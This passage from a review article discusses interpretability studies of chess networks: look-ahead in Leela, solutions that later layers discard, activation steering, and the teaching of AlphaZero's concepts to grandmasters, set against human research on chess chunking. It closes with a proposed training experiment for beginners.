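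These results show that Leela uses information about future moves, but not how it gets that information. It might work through the moves in order, or it might recognise a familiar tactic as a whole, including the square where the rook will land. In one experiment, Jenner and colleagues blocked information about what the piece could do after the third move, which reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. This suggests that Leela analyses consequences to some extent, but they say they don't know the exact procedure. They also tested only difficult puzzles that the network solved, and only one line of play in each.

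*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer and alternative lines. Information about the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle, with weaker evidence for the seventh. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that the network evaluates more than one line.

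The effects varied greatly between types of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as when a pawn captures a sacrificed knight. Cruz sees signs of similar mechanisms for the third, fifth and seventh moves. But such specialised parts could belong to a collection of learned tactics rather than one general search procedure.

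Cruz's results also show why probing isn't enough. Probes could find information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear direct effect on the network's choice of move.

### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Information that affects a move's probability may not determine the final choice. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at what Leela would play if it stopped after each of its layers, by skipping the remaining layers and converting the activations directly into moves. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the complete network chose another.

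They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the final layer replaced the solution with a quiet move (neither a check nor a capture). Leela has a separate output that estimates each side's chances of winning. In 97% of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

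Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. The same squares and connections mattered in both sets of puzzles. The network had therefore computed much of the solution, and this made the correct move more likely, but something else outweighed it.

They suspected a learned preference for safe play. They compared the moves that each layer favoured and found that the later layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. They then steered the activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight it gave to those threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

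A preference for safety is a plausible cause, but the steering did more than restore lost solutions. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without steering. Steering may have made the network generally more aggressive, which helps with puzzles because many of their solutions are sacrifices. Leela solved 519 more puzzles in the separate set but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less, so the improvement was not simply due to disturbing the network.

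Leela's complete engine, which adds a search program to the network, can recover forgotten puzzles given enough time. The network suggests moves, the search follows them, and the network then assesses the new positions and suggests more moves. Chase and Simon proposed a similar process for human players. The engine's success shows that recognition and search can work together this way, but not that people combine them like this.

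### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If a unit from a network can guide a person's moves, it may be more than a convenient way to describe activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find new chess concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

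They looked for concepts that distinguish good plans from worse ones. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred sequence of moves and several inferior ones. The researchers looked for an arrow $\mathbf{v}$ with as few active parts as possible that satisfied

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ is the network's activation in the preferred sequence and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ is its activation in an inferior one. The product measures how far each activation reaches in the direction of $\mathbf{v}$. The arrow therefore represents something that the preferred plan has more of throughout. The researchers also reversed the condition to find things that the preferred plan avoids.

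To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and measured its performance on others. They kept a concept only if this version agreed with the final AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the best moves before training, which ruled out 97.6% of the concepts. They also removed concepts that they could describe at least as well with activations from human games as with those from AlphaZero's own games.

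Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or explain the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
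| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

One concept involved manoeuvres that improve White's pieces while creating a weakness for the opponent. In an early puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four after studying.

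These concepts are very different from chunks because they concern plans that can involve different pieces in different places. They are closer to the strategic knowledge that Holding emphasised. Schut and colleagues could describe one of them only roughly, even though a player seemed able to learn it from examples.

The study is better evidence that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero's choices than that they learned these particular concepts. Seeing several surprising solutions may have encouraged them to look for unusual moves in every puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the study had no comparison group for the grandmasters. It did include a comparison for a weaker network, which improved faster on a concept when it trained on examples of that concept than when it trained on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games. The same comparison with people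 would be much more convincing, although few players are this strong.

An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also tested whether such arrows influence AlphaZero's own moves. The researchers used familiar strategic themes, with 100 positions for each, and moved the network's activations further along that theme's arrow. This improved AlphaZero's choices on puzzles that required the theme, and more accurate arrows produced larger improvements. The result supports the method, but the test did not include the new concepts taught to the grandmasters.

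According to the earlier version, grandmasters in the final test often wrote down AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. The researchers suggest that the players returned to more familiar strategies. As in Leela's forgotten puzzles, the right idea was available but did not decide the move. These answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what the grandmasters had learned.

### Comparing the evidence from people and networks

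Researchers can run a network twice on the same position, with and without one feature, and attribute any difference to that change. Because no one can remove the castled-king chunk from a master's memory, human studies rely on differences between players, tasks that disrupt thinking, and training. Training comes closest to a direct intervention because researchers can decide who learns what.

The evidence from networks is stronger on whether a unit has an effect, but the effect doesn't always show what the unit does. In the pawn example, Lin and colleagues showed that a feature mattered without fully explaining how it changed the move.

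A training experiment could test Chase and Simon's proposal more directly than existing recall studies do. Researchers could recruit beginners who know the rules and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups would learn the same 20 formations until they recalled them equally well, but only one group would also learn a typical move for each. Everyone would then choose moves in new positions, some with these formations and some without.

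If only the second group chose better moves, and only in positions with the formations, the improvement would come from the link between pattern and move. If both groups improved equally compared with untrained beginners, knowing the formations would be enough to help, perhaps because it leaves more short-term memory free for calculation. If neither group improved, the chunks players store might do little to guide their moves, at least at this early stage of learning.
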